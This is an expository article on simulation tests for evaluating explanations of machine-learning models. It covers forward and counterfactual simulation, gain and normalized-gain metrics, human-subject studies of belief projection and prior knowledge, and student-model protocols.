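# Simulatability as an evaluation of explanations, and its dependence on who does the simulating

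## What a simulation test is and what it scores

A simulation test evaluates an explanation of a machine-learning model by whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, introduce the idea with two patients whose descriptions match in everything but age. A language model judges from one description whether the patient has heart disease, then explains its verdict. An observer reads the description, verdict and explanation, then reads the other patient's description and predicts the model's next verdict. If the verdict changes with age, an explanation that mentions age should lead the observer to expect the change, while one that focuses on chest pain and cholesterol probably won't.

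The model being explained is the task model (papers also call it the teacher, the reference model or the target model), and the observer is the simulator. Early studies recruited people as simulators. Newer ones often use a small model trained for the purpose or a prompted large language model. The heart-disease test uses a self-explanation, meaning one the language model wrote about its own answer. The same test works for a heat map that marks the influential words of an input, or for a list of concepts that a separate method has found in the model's internal activations.

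A correct prediction by itself is weak evidence that the explanation helped, because the simulator may already know that heart disease becomes more common with age and expect the flip without any explanation. Such knowledge is the simulator's task prior. To measure what the explanation adds, the experimenter also runs the simulator on the same cases without it, and the accuracy in that condition is the baseline. The simulator still sees the first description, the first verdict and the second description, so only the explanation differs between the two conditions.

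### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, set out both standard forms of the test. They complained that researchers mostly relied on recognising interpretability when they saw it. They sorted the alternative evaluations from most to least realistic: experts doing their actual job, lay people doing a simplified task, and a formal proxy with no people. Simulation was one of the simplified tasks.

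In forward simulation, a person is given an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output. The prediction is scored against that output rather than the true answer, so if the model calls a healthy patient sick, "sick" is the correct prediction. In counterfactual simulation, a person is given an input, the model's output and an explanation, and has to say what would need to change for the model to give a different, desired output. The definition also covers "related variants" of this task.

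The heart-disease test is one of those variants, and later work has largely settled on it. Hase and Bansal (2020) adopted it in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They edited the inputs themselves and asked people to predict the output, rather than asking people to edit an input until the output changed, because predictions are easier to collect in bulk than creative edits. They credit the revised version to the 2017 paper in their introduction and mention the difference only in their survey of earlier work. Counterfactual simulation now usually means predicting the task model's output on a changed input after seeing its output on the original.

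*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has a compact way of writing this down. With slightly different letters, let $f$ be the task model, $x$ the original input, $y=f(x)$ the answer, $e$ an explanation of that answer, $x'$ the changed input and $S$ the simulator. The simulator guesses $f(x')$ twice:

$$\hat{y}'_{\text{without}} = S(x, y, x') \qquad\qquad \hat{y}'_{\text{with}} = S(x, y, e, x')$$

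In that paper, an input consists of a context and a question. The changed input keeps the context but has a different question, which can be a much bigger change than altering a patient's age. The original form of forward simulation is simpler, with the simulator guessing $f(x)$ first from $x$ alone and then from $x$ and $e$.

### Transparency, faithfulness and plausibility

"Simulatability" also has a stricter meaning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) counts a model as simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that produces the prediction. He concedes that what counts as reasonable is subjective, but argues that human capacity is so limited that the disagreement can span only several orders of magnitude. He concludes that models with a reputation for being readable can be less transparent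 than a compact neural network. Examples are a linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules and a deep decision tree.

Lipton's definition involves no explanation and doesn't require anyone to predict the model's output. A model could therefore pass a simulation test but fail to meet Lipton's definition. For example, a network with billions of parameters might answer "yes" for every patient over sixty and "no" for everyone else. One sentence of explanation would make it perfectly predictable, but no one could work through its computation by hand. Lipton classes such explanations as post-hoc interpretability, which he contrasts with transparency.

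Simulatability is more often confused with two other properties, faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a text generator that learns from human-written explanations can attach similar ones to a model's decisions, and these can be plausible with no guarantee that they match what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case for a judge who reads such an explanation alongside a forecast that a defendant will reoffend. A printout of all of a classifier's parameters is faithful but not plausible. It contains everything needed to predict the classifier, as Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021)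 point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, but no reader could use it.

A simulation test measures neither plausibility nor faithfulness directly. The simulator has to predict the model's behavior, so an explanation gets no credit for plausibility alone. Simulatability is more closely connected to faithfulness, but researchers disagree about the connection. Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs, and they treat the improvement in prediction as a measure of faithfulness. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, repeat an earlier suggestion that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a human or a language-model judge, though their own interest is in usefulness. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026),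 in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, separate the two altogether, treating faithfulness as an internal property of the explanation and simulatability as what the explanation does for its reader.

That separation is the safer reading. The printout of parameters is faithful but would not help a human simulate the model. An unfaithful explanation, on the other hand, can improve people's performance. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users do better with these highlights because they learn when to trust the model, although the highlighted words had no bearing on any decision. Jacovi and Goldberg have human-computer interaction studies in mind, but the same problem can arise in a simulation test. In a yes-or-no task, a simulator that knows the right answers could work out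 the model's output from the highlights.

Inferring faithfulness from successful prediction requires the further assumption, stated by Jacovi and Goldberg, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They list forward simulation among the methods that depend on it. Other faithfulness tests depend on other assumptions. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all these tests as proxies for a process that no one can observe directly, and warns that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

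### Simulatability gain and normalized gain

Write $\mathrm{Acc}_S(e)$ for the share of test cases in which simulator $S$, with the explanations, predicts the task model's output, and $\mathrm{Acc}_S(\varnothing)$ for the same simulator's baseline. The simulatability gain is the difference:

$$G_S(e) = \mathrm{Acc}_S(e) - \mathrm{Acc}_S(\varnothing)$$

A simulator with a high baseline has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues introduced the normalized gain, which divides the difference by the room that is left:

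$$N_S(e) = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_S(e) - \mathrm{Acc}_S(\varnothing)}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_S(\varnothing)}$$

A normalized gain of 1 means that the simulator predicts every case correctly once it has the explanations. Zero means no net help, and a negative value means that the explanations made the predictions worse. Papers often omit the simulator from their notation. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes it as a subscript on the accuracy, and an example shows why this is useful.

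In a hypothetical example, three simulators read the same explanations of the same task model and predict its outputs on the same cases. There are enough cases that a two-point difference in their scores isn't noise.

| Simulator | Baseline | With explanations | Simulatability gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 75% | +15 points | 15/40 = 0.375 |
| 2 | 80% | 86% | +6 points | 6/20 = 0.30 |
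| 3 | 92% | 90% | −2 points | −2/8 = −0.25 |

Judged by accuracy alone, the explanations look best with Simulator 3, even though they made its predictions slightly worse. Measuring the gain corrects this, but the gain depends on the simulator. It is fifteen points for one, six for another, and slightly negative for Simulator 3. The text of the explanations is the same in all three rows, so inspecting it further wouldn't settle which figure is right, and a simulatability score is defined only for a particular simulator.

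Normalizing doesn't remove the problem. It brings Simulators 1 and 2 much closer together and could easily reverse their order. If Simulator 2 had reached 89 per cent, its gain would still be smaller than Simulator 1's (9 points against 15), but its normalized gain would be larger (0.45 against 0.375). The division also makes errors count for more when a simulator's starting accuracy is high. One percentage point changes the normalized gain by 0.025 for Simulator 1 and by 0.125 for Simulator 3. The normalized gain can't exceed 1, but it can fall far below zero. If Simulator 3 got every case wrong after reading the explanations, its normalized gain would be −11.5.

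Colin and colleagues instead divide accuracy with explanations by baseline accuracy. This ratio is 1.25, 1.08 and 0.98 for the three simulators. Here too, a simulator's maximum score depends on its baseline accuracy.

Averaging over several simulators is a common remedy, but the score then depends on arbitrary choices about how to average and which simulators to include. Averaging the three simulators' accuracies and then normalizing, as Mayne and colleagues do with theirs, gives the explanations a score of about 0.28. Averaging the three normalized gains gives about 0.14. Without Simulator 3, the first method gives 0.35. In 2025, Poché and colleagues took a more cautious approach, comparing the scores of two explanation methods only where everything else was the same, including the dataset, the task model and the simulator, and then counting how often each method scored higher.

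The change of sign in the table is realistic. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations on five simulators, ranging from Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, to Claude Opus 4.8. After training, the task models' explanations helped the weak simulators and hurt the strong ones. The paper attributes the harm to confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, which were often wrong. Explanations may not always help weak simulators, however. In the 2026 experiments of Poché and colleagues, three of four language models gained a little from explanations, and the one that reversed this pattern, Llama-3.1-8B, also matched the task model's outputs less well.

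In the original proposal, Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted an evaluation that would ideally depend only on the quality of the explanation. But they also list the user's expertise among the factors likely to determine what kind of explanation is needed. If they are right about expertise, a simulation test can't meet their ideal, even when every simulator is human.

### Where the explanation appears and how the simulator learns

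Simulation tests with the same name can differ in which input the explanation is for. In the forward test Doshi-Velez and Kim described, the simulator sees an explanation of the same output it has to predict. Hase and Bansal objected that this often makes the task trivial. For example, LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single input, includes a predicted probability in its explanation, so anyone can read the answer from it, a problem researchers call label leakage.

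Their forward test therefore shows explanations only for the examples people study beforehand. People study 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predict its output on new inputs. They then review the same 16 examples, now with explanations, and predict the output on the same new inputs again. Colin and colleagues also hide the explanations during the test, reasoning that someone who has learned the model's rule can apply it unaided. But they assign different people to the conditions with and without explanations, so that improvement from practice isn't mistaken for an effect of the explanations.

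In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed simulators the explanation with the tested input and corrected for leakage in the scoring. A counterfactual test falls in between, because the simulator sees an explanation, but only of the model's answer to the original input. The simulator can still succeed by repeating that answer whenever the edit doesn't change the model's prediction, so Hase and Bansal chose their edits so that the prediction stayed the same only half the time.

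What a low score can mean depends on whether the simulator sees an explanation of the tested input or of earlier examples. If the explanation is of the tested input, the simulator only has to understand it and relate it to that input. If the explanations are of earlier examples, the simulator also has to infer a rule and apply it to a new input. In that case, a gain of zero may mean that the explanations were bad, or that they were good but the simulator failed to generalise from them.

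Tests also differ in how the simulator learns from the explanations. Hase and colleagues trained T5-Base, a pretrained language model, to predict the task model's outputs from inputs and explanations. During training they randomly dropped either the input or the explanation, so that the simulator could also predict from one of them alone, which supplied the baseline. A simulator trained on the task model's outputs, with or without explanations, is called a student model. The simulators in *ConSim* learn by reading a prompt, and their weights don't change. GPT-4o-mini receives about 2,000 tokens that describe the task and, depending on the condition, include some examples and explanations. People also learn by reading, in a session of a few minutes in Colin and colleagues' study.

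The baseline has to match the test condition in everything except the explanations. When the simulator is a trained student model, the baseline is a student that learned from the same pairs of inputs and outputs without explanations, so the gain over it measures what the explanations add. For simulators that read explanations in a prompt, Poché and colleagues used two baselines in 2026, one with only the task description and one that also included examples of the task model's predictions. They compared each kind of prompt with the baseline that matched it. If they had compared a prompt containing examples and explanations with the task description alone, the gain attributed to the explanations would have included the effect of the examples.

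## People as simulators and what they already know

People bring a strong task prior to many simulation tests, since they can already tell a barn from a flagpole and a hostile film review from a friendly one. Experimenters can't remove this knowledge, so they have to account for it in the test's design. Researchers developed many of these designs between 2018 and 2022, using image classifiers and small text classifiers. Their verdicts on particular explanation methods are now dated, but the experiments are still worth studying because they show how easily a person's task prior affects the score. Human testing has continued since then, and in 2026 Hong and Roth compared people with language models as simulators.

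### The experiment by Hase and Bansal

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had each taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and tested them in person. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used census-style records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each student worked with one dataset and one explanation method, and ten returned for a second round with a new pairing. The analysis covers 39 tests and 2,166 predictions.

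The students saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME listed five features of the input with their estimated weights.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the prediction would very probably stay the same.
- Decision Boundary showed a series of small edits that ended in the opposite prediction.
- Prototype showed the learned example that the input most resembled, along with the features that mattered for the resemblance. It is a classifier in its own right, which produces the explanation as well as the prediction.
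- Composite combined the other four.

The forward test followed the two-round procedure described earlier, with 16 or 32 new inputs to predict. Students couldn't look back at the examples while predicting, and some complained that they had trouble remembering what they had learned. The counterfactual test also had two rounds, the first without explanations and the second with them. In both rounds, students saw the true label of the original input and the model's prediction.

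The most important control is for what students already know about the task. The text model was right about 81 per cent of the time and the income model about 83 per cent, so on a random sample of inputs, a student who ignored the model and gave the true answer would have matched it on roughly four items in five. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, which cuts that strategy's score to 50 per cent.

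Their other controls guard against different mistakes. The first round supplies the baseline. In the forward test, the explained examples are separate from the tested inputs, which prevents label leakage. Students also had to answer every item. An Anchor rule covers only inputs that meet its condition, so a method with a few narrow rules would look very accurate if students could skip the rest. Everyone working on a dataset saw the same items, so no method could benefit from an easier set.

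One counterfactual item shows how an explanation could help. The model had classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment", the two words to which LIME gave most of the positive weight. Students given LIME or Prototype explanations correctly predicted that the classification would not change in three of six responses before seeing the explanations, and in five of six afterwards.

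In another item, the edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", among other changes, and the prediction flipped to negative. Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" secured a positive prediction, which doesn't help people predict the output once the word is gone. Across the methods, only 7 of 13 responses were correct after people saw the explanations.

The table shows how much accuracy changed between the two rounds, in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The text and tabular columns split the responses by dataset, and the forward and counterfactual columns split the same responses by type of test.

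| | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average baseline | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

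Only two of the twenty intervals exclude zero, those for LIME on tabular data and Prototype in the counterfactual test. If no method had any effect, chance would still produce about one such result in twenty, so neither finding is secure. The intervals are also too wide to show that the other methods failed. On text, for example, the Composite result is compatible with anything from a loss of seven points to a gain of fifteen.

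Practice effects are also hard to rule out, because no group repeated the test without explanations. In the forward test, the average change across the five methods was almost exactly zero, so practice probably had little effect unless the explanations lowered scores. In the counterfactual test, scores rose with all five methods, by about six points on average. The explanations may have caused this, but students might also have done better because they were seeing the same items again. Prototype's gain of 9.5 points is only about 3.5 points above that average.

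Halving the width of the intervals takes roughly four times as many participants. Poché and colleagues cite the cost of recruiting enough people as a reason to use language models instead. The cost can be modest for a single method, and Colin and colleagues put theirs at about $50 per dataset. At that rate, the 24,560 experimental settings that Poché and colleagues ran on GPT-4o-mini would have cost over $1.2 million.

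Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. On tabular data, Prototype got the lowest average rating (4.20) and LIME the highest (5.36). In the counterfactual test, higher ratings didn't reliably go with correct predictions. Moving from a rating of 4 to 5 corresponded to a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on tabular data. There could be a modest relationship within those ranges, but the ratings couldn't have replaced the test.

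### When explanations add nothing, or help on only some datasets

Two years earlier, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) had found no benefit from explanations. In the study, 280 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, made predictions about a model that answered questions about images. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer, which is forward simulation. Each worker saw one question paired with 100 images, 50 for training and 50 for testing.

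In the exact-answer task, many of the questions did not fit their pictures, such as a question about the colour of an umbrella in a picture with no umbrella. These questions had no correct answer that people could work out by common sense, so the experimenters could test whether people had learned the model's habits. For instance, the model tended to name the dominant colour in the scene, whatever object the question mentioned.

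Workers who learned the model's actual answer after each training item later predicted 51.1 per cent of its answers, against 21.3 per cent for workers who got no feedback. Always giving the model's most frequent answer to the question would have scored 31.4 per cent, but workers without feedback had no way of knowing what that answer was. They predicted whether the model would succeed or fail with 62.7 per cent accuracy, and feedback raised this by 13 points.

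The explanations made no statistically significant difference to workers' performance on either task. Workers saw a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers (with the answers hidden), maps of the image regions and question words that the model weighted most, or heat maps from a method called Grad-CAM. The result was the same with and without feedback, and when the explanations appeared only during training.

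The heat maps contained information about the model's failures, so a lack of information doesn't explain why they didn't help people. A small neural network trained on the questions and the Grad-CAM maps predicted success or failure with 73 per cent accuracy, compared with 65 per cent for a network given ordinary image features instead of the maps. These networks learned from two-thirds of a large dataset, whereas a person had 50 examples, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues draw no conclusion about the relative abilities of people and machines. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

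*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) reports a more favourable result. Its participants also predicted whether a question-answering model would be right, and explanations improved their predictions on the items it got wrong. Explanations that people rated as more helpful were also more likely to help, which Hase and Bansal had not found. But the explanations may have improved predictions on wrong answers either by showing people where the model would fail or by making them more suspicious of it in general. General suspicion would also lead people to make more mistakes on the items the model got right.

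Colin and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 1,150 participants, and found that the benefit of explanations depended on the dataset. They tested six methods that produce heat maps of the image regions behind a classification. Participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its output on seven new ones, and repeated this three times. They could consult the training images during the test, so they didn't have to remember them, which had been a problem for Hase and Bansal's students. One control group saw heat maps of visually striking regions, which had nothing to do with the classifier, in case any extra picture would make people pay more attention.

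Colin and colleagues took different precautions against prior knowledge for their three datasets. One classifier used the background to separate huskies from wolves, and another confused kit foxes with red foxes. For both, half of the images shown were ones the classifier got wrong, so recognizing the animal wouldn't be enough to predict the classifier's output. The third classifier sorted leaves into two plant families that can't be told apart by leaf shape. Few participants would know the botany, so the researchers didn't balance right and wrong outputs for that dataset.

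The table gives accuracy after the last training session for a selection of the conditions.

| Condition | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Unrelated heat map | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Saliency | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |

Over the three sessions combined, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and Occlusion beat the baseline significantly on huskies and wolves, and Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did so on leaves. No method helped on foxes. A researcher who had tested only huskies and wolves would have ranked Grad-CAM first and Saliency near the bottom, even though Saliency was among the best methods on leaves.

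A standard measure of faithfulness, which removes the most important pixels and records how far the classifier's score falls, didn't explain the failure on foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps show people where to look but not what to look for. If a map highlights an animal's ears, the reader still doesn't know whether their width or their pointedness matters. They also found that methods helped less when the highlighted regions looked similar in both classes. This correlation supports their explanation but covers only three datasets, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, readers have to work out for themselves which features of the highlighted region matter.

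### Belief projection

Without other information, people tend to assume that a model will decide as they would. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, call this belief projection and designed an experiment to measure it. Participants saw an image and two categories, such as barn and flagpole, and predicted which one an image classifier would pick. Each of the 631 people whose data they analysed completed 150 trials, of which the classifier got 50 right and 100 wrong.

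A participant who always recognised the image and always expected the classifier to agree would predict every correct output and miss every error, scoring 33 per cent overall. Real participants without explanations came fairly close to this pattern, predicting 85.3 per cent of the classifier's correct outputs but only 32.5 per cent of its errors. Projection was stronger on more familiar categories, where people predicted correct outputs better and errors worse. Someone who knows dogs well can easily tell two breeds of terrier apart, so they don't expect a classifier to confuse them.

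Yang and colleagues chose their explanations with Bayesian Teaching, a method in which a teacher picks examples by estimating what a learner will conclude from them. Let $d$ be the image, $y$ the classifier's output, $\tau$ a set of four training images (two from each category), and $f_L$ a model of the learner. The probability of choosing a set of examples is

$$P(\tau \mid y, d) = \frac{f_L(y \mid \tau, d)}{\sum_{\tau'} f_L(y \mid \tau', d)}$$

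where the sum runs over all the candidate sets. Examples score highly if they would lead the modelled learner to the classifier's output. In practice, Yang and colleagues called examples helpful if $f_L$ exceeded 0.8. They applied the same idea to pixels, which gave heat maps of the regions that pushed the classifier towards its output.

Participants shown category names, helpful examples and heat maps together predicted 44.0 per cent of the errors, up from 32.5 per cent, but their accuracy on correct outputs fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent. Overall accuracy rose from 49.8 to 55.0 per cent. Yang and colleagues conclude that the explanations weakened belief projection.

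The size of that overall gain depends on how many errors the experimenters put in the test. If the classifier is right on a share $p$ of the test items, and $\Delta_{\text{right}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ are the changes in people's accuracy on its right and wrong outputs, the simulatability gain is

$$G = p\,\Delta_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}} = -6.4\,p + 11.4\,(1-p)$$

in percentage points. The following figures assume that people's accuracy on each kind of output would stay the same if the mix changed.

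| Share of items the classifier gets right | Without explanations | With explanations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third, as in the experiment | 50.1% | 55.6% | +5.5 points |
| One half | 58.9% | 61.4% | +2.5 points |
| Nine tenths | 80.0% | 75.4% | −4.6 points |

The gain disappears once the classifier is right on about 64 per cent of the items, so the same explanations given to the same people would have lowered the score for a reasonably accurate model tested on typical inputs. Hase and Bansal balanced right and wrong outputs, which is a sensible way to expose belief projection, but the resulting gain applies only to that artificial mix. Estimating how well users will predict a model in ordinary use requires their accuracy on right outputs and on wrong outputs separately.

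Separate figures for the items the classifier got right and those it got wrong also help to distinguish understanding from general doubt. Without explanations, people predicted the true category on 85 per cent of the items the classifier got right and 67 per cent of those it got wrong. With explanations, the figures were 79 and 56 per cent. People became more doubtful in both cases, but the gap widened from 18 to 23 points, so they also became slightly better at telling which outputs would be wrong.

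The heat maps probably contributed little to that improvement. Across all conditions, they reduced people's tendency to choose the true category by a similar amount whether the classifier was right or wrong (0.56 and 0.43 in log-odds). This looks more like a general loss of confidence in the classifier than an ability to spot its mistakes. Helpful examples, by contrast, improved predictions of correct outputs compared with random examples, but had no significant effect on predictions of errors. They may have worked partly by hinting at the answer rather than by giving insight, because the experimenters had selected them to point towards the output that people were trying to predict.

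### What experts and novices gain

If prior knowledge matters this much, experts and novices should use the same explanations differently. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, compared the two groups in Quizbowl, a trivia game in which a question appears word by word and players buzz in as soon as they think they know the answer. Each player had a computer teammate that suggested answers. It could show its ten best guesses with scores, highlight keywords in the question, and show snippets of the text that supported its top guess, in combinations that varied from question to question. Feng and Boyd-Graber analysed 30 enthusiasts, who answered 1,983 questions, and 30 novices from Mechanical Turk, who answered 600.

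Highlights were the most useful single aid for experts, and supporting text was the most useful for novices. Combining the two helped experts further but not novices, perhaps because the novices had too much to read. Without aids, novices buzzed much later than experts. With aids, novices buzzed at about the same point as experts but were less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the computer too readily, while experts could dismiss its bad suggestions.

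Experts sometimes rejected correct suggestions too. When a question asked for the author of a book, three of them rejected the right answer, Copernicus, because the supporting text said that the book's preface was "not actually by him".

Experts played against one another while novices had no opponents, so the comparison doesn't cleanly test expertise. It also doesn't test simulation, because Feng and Boyd-Graber measured whether people answered the quiz question correctly and how early, and no one had to predict what the computer would guess. An expert could do well by answering from memory, without understanding the computer at all.

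Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, varied the task rather than the people. Participants predicted either whether a defendant would reoffend within two years or what type of forest covered an area, subjects that people feel they know to different degrees. Wang and Yin compared four types of explanation by whether people understood the model, recognised when it was uncertain, and trusted it to the right extent. Only the measure of understanding comes close to simulatability. Its tests included guessing the model's prediction, picking out its most and least influential features, and stating how a feature affected its output.

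Simulatability, decision quality and people's opinions of an explanation should be measured separately, because an explanation can do well on one and badly on another. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared artificial evaluation tasks, including simulation, with real decision-making tasks. Neither results on the artificial tasks nor people's opinions of the explanations predicted how well people did on the real ones. Evidence that an explanation helps people predict a model is therefore not evidence that it would help a doctor or judge make better decisions, or vice versa.

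### Whether explanations need human intuitions

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, give a theoretical reason for this separation. They reviewed 32 experiments with human participants and argue that the quantitative measures of understanding all concern one of three things: the true answer, the model's output, or whether the model is wrong. For an input $X$, let $f(X)$ be the true answer and $g(X)$ the model's output. The model's error is

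$$z(X) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(X) \neq g(X) \\ 0 & \text{if } f(X) = g(X) \end{cases}$$

When there are only two possible answers, any two of these quantities determine the third: the true answer, the model's output, and $z(X)$, which is zero when the model is right. A person who knows the true answer can therefore predict the model's output by working out whether it will make a mistake. Belief projection means assuming that $z(X)$ is always zero.

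Chen and colleagues use "intuitions" for whatever a person knows or believes about the task, right or wrong, such as the idea that older defendants are less likely to reoffend. They argue that an explanation computed from a model can help a person without such intuitions learn $g$, but not $f$ or $z$. They assume that the model's output is already its best guess, so an explanation drawn from the same model adds no further information about the true answer. To notice a mistake, a person must compare the explanation with something that didn't come from the model. So a person and a model together can't outperform both the person alone and the model alone unless the person contributes some knowledge of the task.

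This claim is weaker than saying that explanations do nothing without intuitions, because it makes an exception for simulation. Imagine a participant who has never heard of huskies or wolves and sees the husky and wolf classifier's categories only as A and B. The heat maps keep highlighting the ground, and the classifier labels every image with snow as B. She can soon predict the classifier's outputs, including its errors, but she can't tell which outputs are errors. Someone who knows that a husky is still a husky in the snow can use the same heat maps to work out when the classifier will be wrong.

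The example supports the argument, but its explanation is easy to interpret. The participant only needs to recognise snow, and Chen and colleagues exclude general abilities, such as telling colours apart, from their definition of intuitions. The explanations in Colin and colleagues' fox experiment are harder to interpret. If a heat map highlights the ears, someone who knows how the ears of kit foxes and red foxes differ has a good idea of what the classifier might be using, while someone who doesn't must work it out from a few images. Task knowledge can therefore help with simulation even where the theory doesn't require it. It can also mislead, because the classifier may use a different property of the ears from the ones zoologists would mention.

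In some conditions of their experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the category names with "Category A" and "Category B" and let participants learn the categories from example images. People predicted the classifier slightly less well without the names, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The small difference fits the idea that people can still simulate a classifier with less task knowledge. But the evidence is weak, because a participant who sees two pictures of barns knows that Category A means barns.

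The argument also applies only to explanations derived from the model itself. The supporting text in Quizbowl came from Wikipedia and old quiz questions, so it could teach a player something new about the answer. In one snippet, players read that Thoreau had refused to pay a poll tax because he opposed the Mexican-American War. With that snippet, three experts identified his essay *Civil Disobedience* before the question was half over, whereas no expert got the answer without it until 72 per cent of the question had appeared.

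Chen and colleagues tested the role of intuitions by controlling what participants could know about the task. Participants agreed with the model's predictions more often when the experiment removed their intuitions, and also when an explanation matched the intuitions they had. Since participants could see the prediction before deciding whether to agree, these results concern reliance on a model rather than simulation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't directly confirm their theorems.

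## Student models trained on explanations

People get tired, bring their own opinions to the task, and can study only a few dozen examples in a session, while a student model can study thousands. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) replaced the human participants with a student model and trained it to imitate the task model. The paper appeared in a journal in 2022, so later work often cites it with that date.

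They introduce the idea with the example of university admissions. An applicant who wants to predict a committee's decisions can study past applications and their outcomes. If the committee also gave reasons for those decisions, the applicant should learn its criteria faster, unless the reasons are uninformative, such as "we received far too many applications". The improvement in the applicant's predictions about new cases, which come without reasons, measures how useful the past reasons were.

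### The protocol

The procedure has four steps:

1. Take $n$ inputs and record the task model's output $\hat{y}_i = f_T(x_i)$ for each. The true labels play no part.
2. Generate an explanation $e_i$ of each output with the method under evaluation.
3. Train one student on the pairs $(x_i, \hat{y}_i)$, which form the dataset $\hat{D}$, and an identical one on the triples $(x_i, e_i, \hat{y}_i)$, which form $\hat{E}$.
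4. Give both students new inputs without explanations, and count how often each one agrees with the task model.

The share of agreement is the simulation accuracy:

$$A(f_S, f_T) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{1}\{f_S(x) = f_T(x)\}\big]$$

Here $f_S$ is the trained student, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is one when the student and the task model agree and zero otherwise. The simulatability gain is $A(f_{S,\hat{E}}, f_T) - A(f_{S,\hat{D}}, f_T)$.

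Withholding the explanations in the last step prevents label leakage, because a highlight that reveals the output can't help a student model that receives only the input.

A printout of all the task model's parameters would still score well as an explanation, because a student with the same architecture could use it to copy the model, even though it would be useless to a person. Pruthi and colleagues rule this out by allowing only formats that people can read, such as highlighted words, and by including students whose architecture differs from the task model's.

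### How explanations enter training

In the classification experiments, an explanation marks each word of the input as important or not. Pruthi and colleagues used these marks in two ways. The first, attention regularization, works on a student's attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to its representation of the text. A penalty pushes the weights towards the marked words. Written as a loss that training minimises, it is

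$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(\alpha_{\text{exp},i} \,\|\, \alpha_{\text{student},i}\big)$$

The distribution $\alpha_{\text{exp}}$ spreads its weight evenly over the marked words and puts almost none elsewhere. The KL divergence measures how far the student's attention is from that distribution, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

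In multitask learning, the student has to predict which words the explanation marks as well as the task model's output:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\log p(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i; \theta) + \log p(e_i \mid x_i; \phi, \theta)\big]$$

Both predictions use the parameters $\theta$, while $\phi$ is used only to mark words. If finding the important words requires the same knowledge as classifying the text, training on one task should improve performance on the other.

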